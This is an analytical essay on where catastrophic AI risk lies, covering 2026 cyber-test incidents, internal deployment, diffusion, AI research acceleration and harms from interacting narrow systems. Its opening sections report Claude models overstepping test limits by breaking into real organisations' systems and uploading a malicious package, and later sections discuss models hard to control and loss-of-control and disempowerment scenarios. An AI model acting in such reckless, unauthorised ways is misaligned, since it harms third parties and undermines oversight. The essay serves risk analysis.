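In 2026, developers disclosed several cases in which frontier models entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI announced on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, and nine days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

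In all four cases, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer as a cybersecurity exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run and broke into real organisations' systems. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and real systems installed it.

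Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

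These incidents support the claim that risk depends on a system's ability. A fraud scorer with the same accidental internet connection would have kept scoring payments. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote, from evidence published before December 2025, that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. The incidents suggest that AI has improved since then. Working for 34 hours doesn't prove that a model can carry out any long plan, but it is much closer to the sustained operation that loss of control would require.

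These four incidents were far from catastrophic. The testers had told the models to attack something and had turned off the cyber safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Developers did not run comparable tests on narrow models, so the incidents are not a controlled comparison. A correct configuration would probably have prevented all four, but it would not prevent every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

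Customers could not use two of the four models in Anthropic's assessment. One was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the other was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

### Models with no customers

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the world's most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that develop them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an example from August 2026, when Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. It had no plans to release Model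 2.

By November the gap seemed larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, or even whether to train new ones.

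Mills relies on unnamed people and gives no test results that outsiders could check, so it remains uncertain how hard the models are to control. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The surveys of financial firms, banks and US agencies covered organisations that use AI, so they would not include a model that no customer can buy. Banks would give the same answers whether or not an AI company was using an extremely dangerous model for its own research. Even if a survey included AI companies, that model might be counted as one among thousands.

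Internal models may also have more opportunity to do harm. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies configure them differently, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. An internal coding agent may well need access to a laboratory's code and computers, which a customer-service chatbot doesn't have. Outsiders learn only what the company decides to disclose, whereas drug companies have to submit trial protocols and detailed results to the US regulator before and during testing.

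Companies sometimes release a model but hold back its most dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The US government also had OpenAI limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, after asking Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A company that uses Astra to answer customers' emails may have little idea what the unrestricted model can do.

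The same lack of visibility is a problem for supporters of the concentration view. If the most dangerous systems are the least visible, outsiders can't easily check how many there are, what access they have or how often they misbehave. The evidence is then mainly leaks and company disclosures, both of which are selective.

### How long do a few systems stay few?

Abilities that first appear in frontier models tend to spread. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards fairly easily, and its developer can't recall it.

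Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can't advance the frontier, but it can shorten the time during which only a few companies have a dangerous ability. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning one model this way, though that excludes the much larger cost of the original training.

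If there are many followers, together they could carry more risk than the leaders. Suppose that a year from now 500 organisations each run a system one tenth as dangerous as the frontier systems in the earlier calculation, with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. That is probably too high, since many of the systems would be near-copies with the same flaws, and people would have had a year to strengthen their defences. But the example shows that monitoring only the top five systems could miss most of the danger.

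A supporter can reply that the risk lies in every system above some dangerous level of ability, however many there are. This seems right, and fraud scorers would still be irrelevant, because the followers are general models too. But the risk would no longer be limited to a few systems, and a count of narrow uses could include many of the dangerous ones, since a product like the complaints desk may contain a capable general model.

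Another objection is that some catastrophes may not need a highly capable agent. Chin counts gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk as catastrophic risks, and notes that harm can arise from interactions that nobody can trace to a single agent. In *Why do we care about agency for alignment*, one contributor could imagine training that produces a system which mostly follows rules of thumb and isn't a full agent but still threatens human survival, though they thought this unlikely. The more realistic such routes are, the smaller the share of total risk that comes from the most capable systems.

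### The disputed size of the frontier risk

The 1% in the sum is invented, and informed people disagree widely about what should replace it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Seven months of progress may explain some of the difference.

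Developers have also disagreed with each other at the same moment. In August OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were judging different models, and both had commercial reasons to reassure some audiences and impress others. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases.

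## The case that old models in service show slow diffusion

If a few general systems carry most of the risk, it matters how long people have to prepare for them. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave a fairly reassuring answer, which they call "AI as normal technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Part of their evidence is that courts, insurers and other institutions still rely on very old kinds of model.

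### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products, such as a code editor with a language model inside it. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives people who make simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

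A developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to test it, retrain staff, rewrite procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Progress is slowest where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers had to expand testing on real roads cautiously. Electricity's effect on productivity also took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around the production line.

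In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They conclude that society has many opportunities to intervene between development and deployment.

### Fifty predictive systems and a sepsis alarm

The evidence about old models comes from a project on *predictive optimization*, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The project listed about 50 applications, including predictions of insurance risk and child maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most of these applications used regression, a decades-old technique that adds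 up weighted factors, and that the factors were fairly few and chosen by hand. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were rare. None of the applications used transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields diffusion lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons. The list supports the claim about the lag better than the claim about safety. It comes from a project in which Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents to argue that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. It doesn't show how many institutions use each application, what they have bought recently, or why they kept regression. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere that some outcomes, such as elections, depend so much on chance that more computation hardly improves the forecast.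 If reoffending is like that, a court loses little by keeping an old formula and may be keeping it for reasons unrelated to caution.

Their hospital example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That input revealed the diagnosis in past records but was no help with patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet.

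This explains why a careful hospital would be slow to adopt a complex model, but hospitals adopted this one and learned of its failures afterwards. The example is therefore better evidence that adopting such models slowly would be wise than that hospitals do so.

### How far Narayanan and Kapoor take the argument

One could argue that because institutions have kept narrow models for decades after better methods appeared, they will take just as long to hand important work to general agents, which will give society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor make part of this argument. They predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm for high-consequence tasks and that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also say we needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities improve.

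Narayanan and Kapoor do not base their case for safety on old models, though. Their economic argument is that better technology will not remove the barriers to diffusion. Their separate safety argument is that people can control AI systems through methods such as monitoring, limited access and automatic cut-offs, without first solving the problem of giving the systems the right goals. They say that a reader can consistently accept one argument and reject the other. They also warn that AI's social effects are hard to predict, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

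*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, reports a broader economic argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that slow-moving institutions will prevent both an AI-powered growth explosion and rapid job displacement. Even if that is right, a catastrophe would not require growth or employment to change quickly.

### Three reasons to keep an old model

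An organisation may keep a narrow model because of *friction*. It would be better off with a newer system, but the old one is integrated with its other software, a regulator has to approve any change, or nobody has time to manage the switch. It may instead keep the model because of a *cost or accuracy advantage*. For example, a fraud-scoring model can return a result in a tenth of a second for a tiny fraction of what a language model would cost. Or it may keep the model because of *adequacy*. A newer system would be somewhat better, but the old one does the job well enough that the improvement isn't worth paying for.

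The continued use of an old model is evidence of slow diffusion only when friction keeps the organisation from adopting a technology it would benefit from. A bank that would choose the same fraud scorer again tomorrow is not late in replacing it. The same bank might adopt a coding agent next week, since it has no reason to treat the two decisions alike.

One way to tell friction from the other two explanations is to look at organisations with little old software to replace. If friction were the main cause, young companies should use fewer classical models than old ones. In the Cambridge survey described earlier, financial technology companies were slightly more likely than traditional institutions to use classical machine learning. The difference is small, and some financial technology companies are no longer young, but friction would produce the opposite difference. The 13 banks in the European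 Central Bank's workshops gave mixed reasons for not using generative models in credit scoring. Cost points to an advantage for the old methods. Development time is closer to friction, and trustworthiness could be either, depending on whether the newer models are less reliable or the banks haven't checked.

US federal agencies also reported 289 more non-generative uses of AI in 2024 than in 2023. The difficulty of replacing old systems can't explain why agencies add new ones of the same kind, though some of the added uses may have existed before without being reported.

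### The installed stock lags behind new choices

Even where friction is the cause, a count of models in service says little about what buyers now prefer. Take an economy in which organisations replace 10% of their remaining narrow systems each year and choose a general model every single time. The share of the original systems left after *t* years is 0.9 multiplied by itself *t* times, or 0.9ᵗ. Half are left when 0.9ᵗ = 0.5, which gives:

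t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

So a survey taken six years after every buyer had switched would still show most of the old systems running. This result depends heavily on how quickly owners replace their systems.

| Replaced each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years | Half left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 3.1 years |

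Very different preferences can also produce the same count. If organisations replaced 20% of their narrow systems each year but chose general models for only half of the replacements, they would again convert 10% a year, and the narrow share would follow the same curve. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to ask organisations what they installed this year.

The federal figures show the lag. Generative AI made up 25% of all reported uses in 2024 but 46% of the uses added since 2023 (250 of 539). Its share of the total therefore understates its popularity among new projects by about half.

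The lag gives some protection. If a hospital replaces its systems over ten years, a fault in the new kind of system will reach its patients gradually, and other hospitals can learn from the first failures. But this applies only to replacement, and an organisation can also install an agent beside its old models and give it wide access on the first day. Nearly half of the traditional institutions in the Cambridge survey were already using or piloting agents.

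### A billion users and modest productivity growth

General models have reached consumers much faster than they have replaced anything in hospitals. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, written about two years after ChatGPT appeared, concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Measured productivity growth looks more ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year before, which is at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

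Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", and that we should ask how long people use AI and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, on the assumption that people get a quarter more done in the hours when they use AI.

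With that assumption, if AI use rose from nothing to 10% of working hours over three years, productivity would end up 2.5% higher, a gain of about 0.8 percentage points a year. Ordinary variation in national statistics could hide much of that, so the 2.1% figure is compatible with quite a lot of diffusion. It also doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else.

ChatGPT's later growth has weakened one of the guide's arguments. The guide inferred that growth had slowed sharply because ChatGPT had gone only from 100 million to 200 million users in the year after its initial surge, but OpenAI has since added about a billion users.

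Software development is a harder test of their view than banking because AI's capabilities are most advanced in software. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into three parts, which are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. AI compresses the second part, but they think better models alone will not automate the other two. They say there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once its abilities pass some threshold.

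For safety, access to a model can matter more than how many working hours involve AI. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs a capable model and an account, whether or not any employer has reorganised around AI. Deployment may therefore be enough to create a danger of misuse, and slow diffusion mostly affects how well the victims have prepared their defences.

### Acceleration before anyone buys the model

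The main reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that AI could become dangerous inside the companies that develop it, before hospitals or banks change anything. If using AI internally speeds up these companies' AI research, capabilities could advance a long way while banks keep using their old fraud models.

The best evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

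The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

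METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

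In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what such a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

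Better algorithms require researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, twice the progress then requires four times the labour, and three times the progress requires nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas being found first, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If labour mattered twice as much as compute, the range would be roughly three to five instead of four to nine.

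There are reasons for caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock-market launch. Salvaggio also describes METR as close to the industry it monitors and says that Anthropic commissioned the report, while METR says that it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Faster progress also doesn't mean that current models are about to cause a disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, although it was plausible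 that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Still, even a modest acceleration in frontier AI would weaken the inference that we have time to adapt because old models are still in use, since a survey of users could not reveal it. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. If it may not be visible even in the public record of frontier models, it certainly won't be visible in the software a bank uses.

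A defender of slow diffusion can rightly answer that a model in a laboratory has to get out before it harms anyone, but it can get out before any customer adopts it. In the incidents described earlier, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and those organisations had not chosen to adopt anything.

### What the two sides agree on

The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the technology. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement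 is achieved.

Critics have questioned whether those outside obstacles apply to AI research. *Lab vs. Life* lists among the assumptions behind slow timelines that AGI may be impossible to develop in isolation from the world. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the name "AI as normal technology". Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most big decisions to AI, and the post doubts that this should be called normal.

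*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps agree on. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agree that before strong AGI, AI will spread gradually and behave like a normal technology. They also agree that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think reaching strong AGI would require a long period of feedback from the real world, while the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

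Persisting narrow models can't decide between them, since both sides expected gradual diffusion up to that point.

Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Mills reported that by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That comes close to independent scientific discovery, though it is mathematics and a person was involved. They also expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", because other parts would hold it back. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that the company has reached it. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of November 10 that it had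 met the threshold based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

In September 2026, before METR's report, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI was leading, arguing that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process and that neither guarantees faster progress. Researchers who all use similar models may also converge on similar ideas, so that each produces more while the field learns less. METR's result is evidence against the first point for well-specified tasks. It can't settle the point about similar ideas, because benchmarks don't measure whether a field is running short of new ones.

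But Narayanan also thinks the remaining human bottleneck is essential to keeping control, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could break it. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than training compute. The joint statement in Asterisk likewise describes rapid improvement in secret as dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and recommends that information about capabilities and safety incidents flow quickly from AI companies to the public.

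## The case that interacting narrow systems are dangerous in themselves

The concentration view and the argument from slow diffusion are both about danger from general systems. A fourth view is that many narrow systems can do great harm by interacting, even if no general agent is involved and each system works as its owner intended. If that is right, each new trading program or pricing model could add to the risk, and the continued use of narrow models would be a reason for concern.

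The earlier calculation, in which a million narrow models looked harmless, left out catastrophes that happen only when many models fail together. Chin connects these with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts are closely linked, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even if each part seems to be working properly. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain, where a minor disruption could bring down the whole system.

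### The crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices plunged on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff from two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined the causes in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Traders had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, as CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton recalled in *Crash Cart* (2010). One institution then used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

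The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule works when high volume means there are plenty of buyers, as it usually does. But many of the contracts went to high-frequency trading programs, which rarely hold contracts for long. They quickly resold them, often to each other, and each resale counted as volume. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in one minute, the selling program would aim to sell 4,500 in the next. If the high-frequency programs then traded among themselves until volume doubled, it would aim to sell 9,000, although no new buyer had appeared.

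Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

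The crash did not require any of these programs to plan, learn or malfunction. The high-frequency programs apparently traded much as they had on the previous three days. But Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". People also contributed to the crash by deciding to sell $4 billion of futures in a nervous market with a program that ignored the price.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

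Programs that learn can also develop harmful joint behaviour that nobody designed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple pricing programs in a simulated market, running each experiment 1,000 times. In the basic version, two programs set prices for two identical firms. In each round, both chose a price at the same time, and each received its firm's profit as a reward. The programs could take recent prices into account, but they could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

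They used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry gives the total future profit that a program can expect if it charges a certain price in a certain situation, where the situation consists of the recent prices. After each round the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

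The learning rate α determines how much the latest round changes the estimate, and δ determines the weight of future profits relative to present ones. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better price.

The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat below the monopoly price. If one program undercut the other, both charged low prices for a limited period and then gradually returned to the high price.

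An example with invented numbers shows why undercutting stops being attractive. Suppose each firm earns 10 per round at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, then 6 in each of three rounds of low prices, and then 10 per round again. If δ is 0.95, keeping the high price forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 200. Undercutting once is worth:

15 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 6 + 0.95³ × 6 + 0.95⁴ × 200 ≈ 194.2

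Suppose α is 0.1 and a program starts with an estimate of 205 for undercutting. If its estimates for the later rounds are accurate, each attempt to undercut moves the estimate for undercutting a tenth of the way towards 194.2. After six attempts that estimate is below 200, and the program will normally keep the high price, even though nothing in its table refers to a rival or an agreement.

High prices alone do not prove that programs have learned to collude. In an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory and no interest in future profits restricted output even more than far-sighted ones. Such programs can't punish rivals, so they had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. For this reason, Calvano and colleagues examined strategies as well as prices. Economists still debate which simulated results are genuine collusion.

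The result held when the firms had different costs and when demand varied at random. It weakened as the number of firms rose, but collusion was still substantial with three or four. A bigger problem is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. 200,000 rounds would take about 23 years if a firm changed its price once an hour, but less than five months if it changed its price every minute. Prices also started to rise long before the programs finished learning.

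### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so it's hard to tell whether real programs behave this way. The best-known attempt to find out is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studies Germany's retail petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in signs of automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around 2017, which makes the method more credible.

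Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A manager might adopt software because they expect business to improve, for example, in which case the station's margins might have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the stations' headquarters to isolate adoption not caused by local conditions.

The study found that adopting the pricing software raised margins only at fuel stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had simply been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

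That does not show that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as the simulated programs had. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, also raises the possibility of collusion through a shared software supplier. Or the programs might follow a fixed rule of matching any price cut within minutes, so that nobody gains by cutting first.

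The petrol study also suggests that risk depends more on how many narrow systems react to each other than on how many exist. In a market with two stations, the first adoption made no difference to margins, but the second did. The weld inspector at Audi's plant and Stripe's fraud scorer never affect each other, so a million more like them would add no risk of this kind. Ten systems that all react to each other form 45 pairs that could interact badly (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and twenty form 190.

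### Failures with a common cause

Systems that never react to each other can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same data or supplier. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use a model to decide which patients to see first, and that each model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The health service can cope unless 20 or more models fail on the same day. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 40 billion billion.

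Now suppose that all 100 hospitals buy the model from one company, and that one day in a thousand the company releases a faulty update that disables every copy. Other faults are slightly rarer than before, so each hospital's model still fails about 1% of the time. All 100 will now fail together about once every three years. No hospital could discover this by testing its own model, because the model's failure rate is the same in both cases.

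Narrow models can have a common source of this kind. A mistake in Meta's GEM, for instance, could affect all the smaller models that learn from it, which only rank advertisements. Three providers account for over 80% of general-model deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. A narrow product built on one of their models, such as a complaints desk, could inherit that model's faults.

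Sharing an input can cause problems even when no system is faulty. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of nine language-model agents chose where to send requests. Each group could complete at most eight requests. In some groups all nine agents received the same random number, and in others they received different ones. The experiments used the same numbers and prompts overall and changed only the grouping. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but groups with a shared number wasted more capacity. An average can hide this problem, because agents that choose a service half the time might split evenly in every group, or they might all choose it in half of the groups.

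These agents were general models, but the same thing could happen more reliably with many narrow ones. Two copies of a fraud scorer will normally give the same payment the same score. If every bank used that scorer, they would all miss the same fraud, whereas banks with different models might catch some of it.

### Critch's production web

High profit margins at petrol stations are far from catastrophic. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to show how interactions between companies and AI systems could cause human extinction without any single culprit.

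In Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. The web supplies people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that it is working against their long-term interests, they depend on it too heavily to stop it. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

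Critch also tells a version in which engineers are automated before managers, and another in which banks keep up by automating themselves. The ending is the same because competition drives the process in every version. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin. Correcting or shutting down one AI system might therefore achieve little, since a competitor would take over its role. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making individual systems safer.

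The main objection is that the story seems to rely on ordinary misalignment. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it would warn them about the danger and secure the food and water they needed. Critch replied that a company's board might tell its AI to stop checking decisions with it because the checks were slowing the company down. Each board would prefer that all companies kept the checks, but none would want to be the only one that did. People could plausibly lose a good deal of control this way. It's less clear why the companies would keep competing until nobody could breathe, when their owners and AI systems all had strong reasons to agree on a limit.

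The story also depends on very capable software. The first product combines language processing with planning, and its successors replace chief executives, write programs and negotiate deals. In principle, thousands of specialised services could do all this, so the story doesn't require a single general agent. But together they would have to cover almost everything that companies do, and today's fraud-scoring and weld-inspection systems don't.

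### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain in more detail how people could lose control without a sudden takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for labour has long accounted for about 60%. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer employees, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Governments funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

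In this account, each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want. Institutions also would not necessarily correct one another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, this would protect people from unemployment but make them more dependent on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on general capability even more clearly than Critch's does. They contrast AI with earlier machines that automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, after which people moved to more complex work. AI could be different because it may outperform people in nearly all kinds of mental work, leaving them no other work to move to. By that contrast, a model that only scores payments would belong with the earlier machines. They say algorithms for trading, logistics and product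 recommendation already make some economic choices, but they consider the share small.

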